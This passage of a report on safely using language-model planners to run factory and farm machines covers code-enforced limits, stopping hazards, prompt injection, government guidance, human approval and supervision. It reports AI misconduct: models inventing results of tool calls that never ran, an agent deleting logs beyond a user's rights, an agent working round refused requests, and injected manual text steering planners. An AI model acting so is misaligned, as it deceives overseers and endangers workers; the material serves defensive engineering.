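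The result supports putting limits in code. But a fixed check gives the same answer every time, so repeating a scenario with four models mostly tests whether the program works as written. The zero is little evidence of safety against dangers that the five rules leave out. For example, two consecutive moves of 40% of the range would presumably pass, although together they exceed the limit for a single move. Every scenario called for a refusal, so the test didn't measure how often the checks block legitimate work. The simulated controller also had no real motor that could overshoot or stick.

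An agent can also bypass all five checks if it can open its own connection to the motor controller or edit the file that contains the limits. The same applies in a factory, where the planner's account should have permission only to call skills.

In APEXA, the link between the models and their tools sometimes dropped a call without an error message, and the models then described results from an analysis that had never run. The software now withholds the answer if a model tried to call a tool and none ran. On a production line, this safeguard would catch an invented inspection result, but not a silent fault.

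### A safety rule drafted by a language model

A language model can also help write safety rules before the robot starts work. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system in which a model reads a machinery safety standard and drafts a rule in mathematical form for engineers to verify. The language model is not used while the robot runs. Two small computers independently detect people in camera images and apply the fixed rule, and each monitors the other for faults.

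Over 10,000 cycles, the longest time from image to decision was 57.66 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 9 centimetres. That time excludes braking, and the longest time in a test is not a guaranteed maximum. Most of the faults that the researchers introduced were detected within about 50 milliseconds, but a failed sensor took two seconds to detect because they had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. The second computer should still provide protection, unless glare or dust has blinded both cameras.

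The drafted rule is itself a good example of why engineers have to check such work. It requires a distance of at least

v·T + 1.5·d

where v is the greatest speed at which the person and robot approach each other, T is the time from image to decision, and d is the robot's braking distance. The earlier illustrative values give 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15, or 0.49 metres, less than half of the 1.09 metres from the standard formula. The rule leaves out the distance the person walks while the robot is braking, which is 0.48 metres in this example. The factor of 1.5 looks like a cautious margin but adds only 0.08 metres. An engineer who compared the two formulas would find the gap in a few minutes, but one who trusted the model's reading of the standard might not look for it.

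Huang and colleagues also tested whether image-recognition models could identify unusual objects or dangerous behaviour, such as a person falling. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and scored 0.45 on one set of objects. Such a system might alert a supervisor, but it is far too unreliable to control when a robot stops. The researchers do not claim that any part of their system is certified.

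### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping has been the safe response so far, and it nearly always is for a robot arm that moves wooden blocks. But Nesti and colleagues' pendulum would have fallen over if they had cut its power, and some industrial machines have the same problem.

A walking robot has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards a person when the alarm comes. Because stopping time varies, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the longest time measured in tests, and describes the resulting separation distance as a bounded estimate, not a certified value.

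A suspended load can keep moving after the crane stops. If a crane trolley moving at 1 metre per second stops at once, a load hanging 4 metres below it swings about 0.64 metres past the stopping point and then back. The trusted controller should slow the trolley gradually to limit the swing, and the protected distance has to cover the slower stop and any remaining swing. Cutting the power can be worse, because a brake that needs electricity to hold lets the load fall, and a vacuum gripper may drop its part. Designers therefore use brakes with springs that close them when the power fails, and grippers that hold without power.

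An industrial process may continue after the machine has stopped. A robot that freezes while pouring molten metal keeps pouring, so it has to tilt the ladle back before it stops. In a chemical reactor that produces its own heat, closing the feed valve is usually right, but also switching off the cooling and the stirrer could cause the runaway reaction that the stop was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore have to work out the safe response for each stage of the process in advance.

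A tractor driving down a slope may be unable to stop. Its maximum deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the grip of the tyres and θ is the angle of the slope. With a grip of 0.3, a tractor can brake at 2.9 metres per second squared on level ground, but at only about 1 on a 20% downhill slope. If rain reduces the grip to 0.2, the braking force only just balances gravity's pull down the slope, and the tractor keeps sliding at the same speed. Turning sharply to avoid an obstacle could tip it over. The tractor therefore needs protection before it starts down, either from a speed limit at the top of the slope or from a rule that closes the slope after rain.

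An ordinary stop can also leave a person trapped between the robot and a fixture. ISO 10218-2 therefore has sections on preventing trapping and on moving a robot without drive power, so that someone can push the arm away.

Before any of these machines starts a stage of movement, such as the crane's lift or the tractor's descent, the planner has several seconds to spare, and conventional software can check that a safe way out exists from every point of that stage. If any point lacks one, the machine should wait where it is. Once the stage has begun, the planner is too slow to choose an escape, so the trusted controller has to carry out the one that engineers prepared.

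### Harm within the limits

A sprayer can follow its route, keep to its speed limit, stop for people and stay inside the field while applying the wrong chemical. If the planner confuses two tanks and sprays beans with a weedkiller meant for maize, the whole crop may die without setting off an alarm, because the position, speed and pressure readings are all correct and don't show what is in the tank.

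A scanner at the filling station can read the label on each container, and an interlock can keep the spray valve shut unless the product is approved for the crop in that field. This works like an interlock that stops a machine unless its guard door is closed, but it needs reliable records of the crop and the product. Someone can also pour the wrong liquid into a labelled container, so expensive or dangerous jobs may justify a chemical test or a check by a second person.

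Other harms build up from steps that are each acceptable. If a controller checks each pass against a fertiliser limit of 100 kilograms per hectare, a planner that mistakenly repeats a job at 60 will pass the check twice and apply 120. The controller can prevent this by keeping a running total for each part of the field and comparing that total with the limit. The total has to survive a restart and cover every machine that works there, or a second sprayer will start from zero.

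In a factory, the damage may appear only after the product has shipped. A robot that tightens a valve's screws to the torque for another model moves safely and finishes on time, but the valve may leak a year later. A limit on the robot's maximum torque won't catch this mistake because both torques are within the robot's normal range. The tool has to compare the torque with the value for the product in front of it, and it should identify that product from a tag or barcode rather than from the planner's description.

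## Corrupted inputs and failures shared by many machines

A tag on a valve protects against a planner's mistakes only if the tag is correct. Someone may have put it on the wrong part or altered it on purpose, and almost anything else a planner reads can also be wrong through error or tampering.

### How bad information reaches the planner

Much of a planner's prompt comes from outside the control system. Work orders arrive from customers through the business software. Assembly procedures come from manuals, which AssemPlanner's language model reads in advance. Sensors add labels such as "defective", and a model that accepts images also receives any text the camera captures. MCP servers supply the tool descriptions. In systems with several agents, such as the block factory, each agent also reads messages that another language model wrote.

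A corrupted text may contain a false fact, such as a torque of 12 newton-metres for a screw that needs 8. It may also contain an instruction, such as a line in a supplier's manual to skip an inspection. A technician would wonder who wrote that line and why, but a planner may simply obey it, a problem security engineers call prompt injection.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases to explain why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A database handles commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can make sure it never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model receives the engineer's rules and the supplier's manual as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Training can make it favour the engineer's rules, but nothing in the process forces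 it to treat the two differently. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented, and he advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks on robots. It also covers jailbreaking, in which a user's prompts get the model to break its rules, and backdoors, in which someone tampers with the model before delivery so that a certain cue triggers harmful behaviour. An attack on a robot has to produce a command that the machine can run, so a typed list of skills stops many attempts. But "move forward" is harmless in an empty field and dangerous next to a person, so a filter that looks for harmful words would miss it. In some experiments cited in the survey, models refused a request in writing but still issued the command. Safeguards therefore have to act on the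 tool calls, whatever the model's written reply.

### Measured defences

Huang and colleagues' survey reports results for several defences. One system combines safety rules in the prompt, a record of the robot's state and a check on its commands. It raised task success under injection attacks by 30.8%. Another, SafeEmbodAI, requires a strict output format, keeps a database of past commands and their results, and checks that the robot has enough room to move. Under attack, robots using it scored 267% higher on a measure of how well they explored their surroundings for the mission. RoboGuard, described earlier, reduced unsafe plans the most.

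A 267% rise multiplies the original score by 3.67, which could mean an improvement from 5% to 18% or from 25% to 92%. Both figures measure how much of its job the robot completed and don't directly count dangerous actions. Each system combines several defences, so the totals don't show which one helped. According to the survey, most evaluations took place in controlled simulations, and designs in which one language model reviews another often use models from the same family.

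### What each defence leaves open

Developers can separate data from commands by putting outside text between markers and telling the model to treat it as data. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the text. When the planner needs only a few facts, conventional software can pass it values instead of sentences. If a tag reader accepts only an eight-digit product number, the tag can't carry an instruction, though it can still carry the wrong number. A manual contains too much information to pass on this way.

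Restricting a planner's permissions limits what it can do if it is misled. David C cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier cannot start the factory's machines, so the model that reads the supplier's manual shouldn't be able to either. That model can extract the procedure for an engineer to approve, and a planner with access to the machines can then work from the approved version.

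*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, recommends a similar division between agents that read and agents that act. It also advises checking permissions at every call, because a permission granted at start-up may no longer be appropriate hours later. In one invented scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's computers. An employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs even though the employee had no right to delete them. The general OPC UA tools described earlier carry the same risk. Even with narrow permissions, a planner that may call Deliver can still deliver the wrong plate.

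Manufacturers can digitally sign their skill descriptions, which lets software verify who published a description and that nobody has changed it since. This matters because models choose tools largely by their descriptions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that models pick persuasively described tools more often, and that attackers may publish harmful tools under familiar names. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, described in a uniform, neutral style.

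A signature shows where a description came from, but not whether it is accurate. The Stuttgart prompt that used two names for one conveyor function could have carried a valid signature. Someone may also have changed the program behind the description. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports a warning from US agencies about attempts to download malicious project files and change the data on operators' screens. The agencies' July update explains how to detect changes in reusable modules of PLC code. The warning concerns controllers connected to the internet, not language models, but a planner would call an altered module through its genuine, signed description.

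Network separation keeps most outsiders away from the machines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. This suits a model that advises people, but a planner that runs machines needs an inbound connection. Engineers therefore have to restrict that connection, for example with a gateway that accepts only approved skill calls. Work orders and manuals must still reach the planner, and a corrupted one will arrive by the same permitted route.

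In May 2026, CISA also urged operators of essential services to prepare to run for weeks or months while disconnected from business networks and suppliers' networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. A plant with a cloud-based planner would have to use conventional control or manual operation during that time. The head of Xage Security, which sells security products, objects that isolation is not enough if an intruder is already inside the network.

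Fixed limits outside the model, such as the motor limits in APEXA, hold no matter how badly someone has misled the planner. David C puts more weight on them than on keeping bad text out. As with the valve screws, these limits don't stop a wrong value that falls within the permitted range. They also need to come from a separate source, because if the maximum torque comes from the same corrupted manual as the plan, the error affects both.

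Logs help people find an attack and work out what happened. An attacker usually needs several attempts, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. The planner should not be able to write to the logs, which need to record its actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. In November 2026, CISA recommended keeping logs on a separate platform protected against tampering, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports.

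A log records a harmful command but doesn't prevent it, and a command from a misled planner looks like any other. Replaying the prompt may not reproduce the decision, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Fifty planners that each make a call every four seconds produce 45,000 calls an hour, which is too many for people to read, so software has to select the few that a person should examine.

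### Fifty machines and one mistake

A corrupted manual does more damage if every planner in the company reads it. The same applies to accidental errors in a shared model, map or software update. A shared error can stop all the machines at once, whereas machines that fail for separate reasons usually fail at different times.

Suppose a contractor has 50 farm robots, and each has a 1% chance per day of a fault that stops it until a technician comes. If the faults are independent, an average of 0.5 robots stop each day. The average is the same if the robots never fail separately but there is a 1% chance per day that an error in their shared map stops all 50.

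| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days with none stopped | 60.5% | 99% |
| Days with more than five stopped | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with all 50 stopped | Practically never | 1 in 100 |

If faults were independent, a technician who can restart five robots a day would fall behind about once in 250 years. The shared fault would give the technician ten days' work about every three months. Spare robots would help with independent faults, but spares that use the same map as the other robots would stop too.

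Real fleets have both independent and shared faults, so a contractor who estimates reliability from single breakdowns will underestimate the chance of the whole fleet stopping at once. Shared faults can also do worse than stop the robots. If the shared map puts a field's boundary 20 metres too far out, all 50 robots may drive past the real boundary.

Errors can also spread from one machine to the next. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may accept another agent's false output as true and act on it. If one robot in a fleet wrongly reports that a gate is open, several others could head towards the closed gate.

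### Staged updates, varied checks and local refusal

With staged updates, the contractor installs a new version on a few robots and waits before giving it to the others. If an update stops every robot within a day, trying it on two robots first means that only two stop instead of all 50. Less obvious faults take longer to find. Suppose a bad update causes a visible failure on 5% of the days that a robot runs it. A trial on two robots has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault within a day, and about a 50% chance within a week. If the contractor then extends the trial to ten robots for a second week, the chance of finding the fault before the other 40 receive the update rises to almost 99%.

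This calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely every day. A braking error that appears only on wet ground could pass a two-week trial in dry weather, then affect the whole fleet the first time it rains. Testing in varied conditions would help more than testing more robots in the same field. Silent faults can also pass a trial unless someone measures the results, such as how much seed each robot has actually planted.

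Staging updates delays security fixes by two weeks for most of the robots. It also requires control over which version each robot uses. If the language model runs in the cloud and its supplier can replace it without notice, every robot gets the new model at once. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping the ability to return to a version known to work, though this won't undo what the robots have already done, such as spreading fertiliser on a field.

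A check protects against an error shared by many machines only if the check does not have the same error. Suppose a program compares each route with a boundary from a separate land survey and catches nine in ten errors in the planner's map. The shared fault in the example would then get through once in 1,000 days instead of once in 100. If the program used the planner's own map, it would catch none of these errors.

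The contractor could also run half the fleet on one language model and half on another. If each model had a 1% chance per day of an error that stopped its 25 robots, and the errors were independent, one half would stop about every 50 days, and both would stop together about once in 10,000 days. The average loss would stay at half a robot's work per day, but the contractor would have smaller, more frequent stoppages and two systems to maintain. Two models that read the same corrupted manual may still make the same mistake.

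Local refusal means that each robot checks each command against its own sensor readings and limits, and can decline it. If a central planner sends all 50 robots a bad command and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing, about five will carry it out. But if they all run the same flawed checking program, all 50 may carry it out. A check that is too strict also refuses valid commands. With 20 commands per robot per day and a false refusal rate of 1%, someone has to deal with ten false refusals a day across the 50 robots.

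Refusals are also useful as a warning. Ten false refusals in a day will usually be spread out, so if five robots refuse similar commands within a few minutes, the fleet manager should stop sending those commands to the other robots until someone has found the cause.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The main government document on using AI in operational technology is CISA's voluntary guidance of December 2025, which nine agencies from seven countries wrote for operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

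In their guidance, CISA and its partners expect predictive models to work close to the machines, for example detecting early signs of wear, and language models to work mostly in the business layers, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A planner that calls skills on a running line works closer to the machines than those layers. CISA and its partners don't forbid this, but they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Operators should test the system away from the live plant first, set thresholds below which control returns to conventional automation, and ask suppliers for a way to switch AI features off.

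No 2026 document seems to have replaced this guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers AI agents in general and refers readers to the December document for governance in operational technology. It is stricter in one respect, as it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out driving a sprayer in an open field, though it might allow moving wooden blocks inside a guarded cell.

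Two further documents apply "zero trust" to operational technology. Under this approach, operators assume that an intruder may already be in the network and verify every user, device and message. CISA and other US agencies published the first document in April, covering network zones, supply chains and access controls (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). The National Security Agency (NSA) published the second in October, mainly for defence networks. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the NSA names agriculture among the sectors that attacks could seriously damage, and older equipment may not support the necessary controls.

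In 2026, AI agents under test acted without authorisation on outside computer systems, though not on farm or factory machines. In October, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published voluntary guidance on securing test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

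## Human supervision of the loop

CISA and its partners advise keeping a person in the loop. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim) defines this as the explicit and continuous involvement of people in a system's perception, decisions and control. In practice, the supervisor's job can vary widely, from approving every move of a conveyor to hearing from a robot only when it is stuck.

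### What a person can decide

| Point in the loop | The person's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Goals and limits | Plant beans, but stay five feet inside the boundary |
| Before the plan runs | Whether to approve it | Accept a new assembly sequence after simulation |
| When the planner is stuck | How to handle the exception | Send a technician to a blocked belt |
| While machines move | Whether to stop them | Halt a sprayer that has entered the wrong field |
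| Afterwards | What to change | Correct the map that misled the sprayer |

Early decisions have the widest effect and give people the most time to think. A speed limit, for example, applies to every later command, while an approval covers only one action or plan. A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time, so it can supplement the automatic protection described earlier but not replace it.

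### Approving actions, programs or exceptions

People are not very good at deciding whether to approve each action, although this seems to give them the most control. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions about requests from an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

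In the main example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

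Twenty people used each of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

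People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with this screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A factory supervisor might do worse, because dangerous requests would be much rarer than the one in two in this study and easier to overlook.

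The block factory takes 71 seconds to complete a five-block order without approval. The order involves 18 calls, and at 33.2 seconds each, a supervisor would take about ten minutes to approve them. If the supervisor also refused 14% of legitimate calls, as people did with the last screen, they would mistakenly refuse two or three calls per order.

People soon stop reading approval requests. Of the 16 users of AI agents in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure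 to deliver. A factory therefore shouldn't give a planner more freedom merely because an operator has approved its last 500 requests.

One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent found another way to continue. On a production line, the software should treat a refusal as a limit on the agent's later actions. If a supervisor refuses to restart a conveyor until a technician has inspected it, the filter should remove every call that would start it before the inspection.

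Approving a whole program after simulation takes much less time per order than approving each step separately. If an engineer spends half an hour reviewing a sequence that then produces 100 orders, the review takes 18 seconds per order. Seeing the steps together also makes a missing inspection easier to notice. But the approval covers only that program under the simulated conditions. If the planner changes the sequence after a fault, the new sequence needs approval.

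With intervention by exception, the planner acts within set limits and alerts a person when a check fails or it runs out of retries. This takes the least human time and suits orchard robots that are often out of contact. However, no one is alerted when a fault goes undetected or when the planner makes a mistake that it rates with high confidence, such as reversing a conveyor before anyone knows why it stopped.

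A site can combine the three approaches. An engineer approves the normal sequence, the planner handles small deviations, and a person approves anything that is hard to undo. Someone must then specify which actions belong in each group.

### Authority levels and ADMITBench

A planner's authority level is the set of actions it may take alone, may only propose, or may not take. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, published a framework in August for checking whether a language model's proposed action fits its authority and the situation. The framework has three levels:

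- **A0, advisory.** The model may explain a problem, recommend checks and suggest whom to call. It may not issue a command for the plant to carry out.
- **A1, supervised.** The model may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, provided the plant's procedure allows them at that point.
- **A2, constrained autonomous.** The model may choose from a fixed set of actions within set operating limits.

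A model's authority can shrink during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but model output that describes a need for more authority isn't grounds for expanding it.

ADMITBench tests the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The model's answer becomes a structured record of the action and its parameters, the suspected fault, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the authority level, the model's confidence, and a way to recover if the action fails. Conventional software compares this record with a plant profile, in which engineers have described the equipment, hazards and procedures.

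Suppose a water jacket cools a reactor that produces its own heat. The temperature rises, and a model with advisory authority correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling, then issues a command to open the coolant valve fully. The table shows this invented case at each of the framework's seven tiers.

| Tier | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Pass |
| T1 | Is the evidence current, reliable and consistent with the plant's state? | Pass: the flow and temperature readings agree |
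| T2 | Does the model understand the hazard well enough to justify the action? | Pass: the reactor may overheat |
| T3 | Do the model's authority and the procedure permit the action? | **Fail: an adviser may not operate the valve** |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? | Pass: the temperature falls in simulation |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other permitted ones? | Not ranked |
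| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Yes |

T0 to T4 are gates, and a record that fails any of them gets no overall score. A record that passes all five gets

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where each s is a score from 0 to 1 for the tier with that number. If software applied this formula without the gates, the valve command could score 0.80 despite having no authority behind it (zero for s₃ and one for everything else). The gates prevent a good diagnosis or a promising simulation from making up for a forbidden action.

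The right answer here is "escalate", which means the model should report the loss of cooling to the operator and recommend opening the valve. With A1 authority, it could submit the valve command for approval. The framework's distillation-column profile contains a similar case, D03, in which the model must escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

"Verify" and "hold" are also valid answers. If the flow meter were suspect, the model should request a second measurement before recommending a change. Holding may also be right when the exact fault is unknown. But waiting can be dangerous in an overheating reactor, so T4 checks the consequences over a period set by the plant profile or the evaluation settings. The model can't shorten that period to leave out the overheating.

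The gates use fixed rules, so the same software and profile always give a record the same verdict, even if engineers have entered the wrong temperature limit.

The first release has two profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, both from the same project. Misra and colleagues report no test results for any language model and state that the framework does not show that a system is safe to deploy. Two of the four authors work for a company, Refiant, and the other two, Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London, developed the process-plant designs described earlier. A factory or farm could use the same kind of record, but its engineers would have to write and test a profile for their own machines.

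### Planners that ask for help

Escalation is useful only if the planner recognises when it needs a person. SayCan, an early robot planner, combined a language model's score for each skill with an estimate of whether the skill would work in the current situation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), then added a statistical rule for when to ask for help.

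A robot can use a method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask its user for help. Suppose engineers collect 99 orders for which they know the correct next action, and want the planner's shortlist to include the correct action 90% of the time. They record the score that the planner gives the correct action in each order and use the tenth-lowest as the threshold. For a new order, the planner shortlists every action that scores at least that much. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), the robot carries out the action if only one is on the shortlist, and otherwise asks the user.

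With a threshold of 0.20, if the planner scores assembly station 1 at 0.55 and station 2 at 0.35, both options remain and the planner prompts a person to choose. If station 1 scores 0.90 and station 2 scores 0.06, only station 1 remains and the planner goes ahead with it.

The 90% guarantee applies to all orders, including those on which the planner asks for help. If the planner acts alone on 40 of 100 orders, all ten expected errors could fall among those 40, which would make a quarter of its independent decisions wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new orders resemble the 99 earlier ones, so a new product may require new calibration.

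Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that poorly calibrated scores produce long shortlists, so the robot asks too often. Its method splits the model's reasoning into parts that make the uncertainty clearer before calibration, and this lowered the share of cases that needed help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model to need less help, then applies the usual calibration, and also reports substantial reductions in the need for help.

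None of these methods would necessarily have prevented the 300-foot row, because the farmer's request was clear and a planner could have assigned high confidence to its interpretation.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it as

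fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long that attention takes. If a machine runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes three minutes, the formula gives 30/3 + 1 = 11 machines.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used an earlier version of the formula, which divides the machine's active time by the interaction time. The result is 10 if the machine stands still while the person attends to it. If it keeps working during those three minutes, it is active for 33 minutes and the result is again 11.

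Crandall and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Eleven machines that each need three minutes of the supervisor's attention fill the whole 33-minute cycle, so the supervisor has no time for breaks or other work, and the requests must arrive exactly three minutes apart.

Real requests are less regular. If the running and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 6.4 minutes with 11 machines, and only about 8.4 machines are working on average. The model assumes that the times are exponentially distributed and that a machine needing attention stops until the supervisor has finished with it. With six machines, the average wait falls to 1.9 minutes and the supervisor is busy about half the time.

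Waits are much longer when machines share a fault. If ten machines stop together and each needs three minutes of the supervisor's time, the last waits 27 minutes while the supervisor deals with the other nine. A second supervisor would shorten that wait to 12 minutes, but only if the two can work separately.

Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday in December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. A comment from Stanford CIS notes that some cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Fleet software should therefore group requests that have a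 common cause and put the machine that blocks the others first.

Supervisors' measured workloads vary widely. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that needs someone to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes. If each visit took three minutes, one person could serve five or six such robots at most. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses tests of single robots to estimate that an operator with ten of them would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages do not give an upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

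*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which both common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people managed. The paper attributes the error to the gap between how long a robot can work alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. Interaction time may also rise with the size of the fleet, because the supervisor must choose which machine to help and work out what it was doing. If each interaction took five minutes instead of three, the limit would fall from 11 machines to seven.

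On a farm, the supervisor may have to travel to the machine. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) simulates one person who travels to failed weeding robots. If each three-minute repair first requires a ten-minute journey, the formula gives a limit of only three machines per supervisor.

### Noticing a problem and taking over

A supervisor with enough time may still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and disregard evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen should therefore make refusing a plan as easy as accepting it.

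Experienced workers may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task. The evidence of bias was weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

The closest experiment to industrial supervision used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, and analysed results from 87. The first group had ordinary alarms. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI advice that identified the fault and recommended steps.

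With two simpler faults, the AI advice helped people react and recover faster. The third fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor, and the advice made no significant difference to the outcome. But sorting the alarms reduced errors in this scenario compared with ordinary alarms. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each and the researchers made many comparisons, so neither result is conclusive. Still, a plant should probably sort its alarms before adding a language model that explains them.

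A person needs time to take control of a moving machine. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments with drivers who had to take over from an automated car. The average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A farm robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 5.4 metres in the overall average time and almost 40 metres in the longest study average.

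Unlike those drivers, who were sitting in the vehicle, a remote supervisor may be looking at another machine and first has to find out what has happened. In pilot tests of a drone control system, *FleetScape* (2026) measured about 38 seconds for each intervention by manual control, including five seconds to understand the situation. A machine should therefore reach a safe state before it asks a remote supervisor for help, and stay in that state until someone answers.

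### What an approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instructions word for word, the exact action that will run, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence for that effect. For physical machines, the screen should also show whether anyone can undo the action and what happens if nobody responds. The table uses invented details to apply this to the Stuttgart planner's proposal to reverse a stopped conveyor.

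| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Finish order 12. Do not restart a machine with an unexplained fault." |
| Exact command | `conveyor_1_run('reverse', 2)` |
| Earlier events | The belt failed to move at 10:42, and nobody has found the cause |
| Combined effect | Restarts a faulty conveyor with a workpiece on it |
| Evidence | Position sensor, read four seconds ago |
| Missing evidence | Motor current and a view of the belt |
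| If it goes wrong | The workpiece may jam, and a technician will have to remove it |
| If nobody answers | The conveyor stays off |

Conventional software should fill in these rows from the control system's records. If the planner writes the summary, it may repeat any mistake that led to the proposal. The control system must also run exactly the command shown on the screen, and require new approval if a parameter or the state of the line changes after approval.

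If the site always forbids such restarts, a precondition should block the command before it reaches a supervisor. The approval screen is for decisions that need judgement, such as whether to finish an urgent order on a machine that has begun to vibrate.

### What an incident log should record

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the planner received, what it proposed and what the machine did. The action record in ADMITBench covers much of the proposal. A log for a working site should contain:

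- the original instruction, the authority level and the limits in force;
- the versions of the model, prompt, map, skills and checking rules;
- the sensor readings and documents that the planner used, with their sources and times;
- the proposed action, every check it failed, and the exact command that ran;
- what the approval screen showed, who answered, how long they took and what they changed;
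- the machine's own report and, separately, the measured physical result.

Without a separate measurement, the log would record a silent fault as a success. The clocks on the planner, machines and approval screen also have to be synchronized, or the log may show an approval as coming after the movement it allowed.

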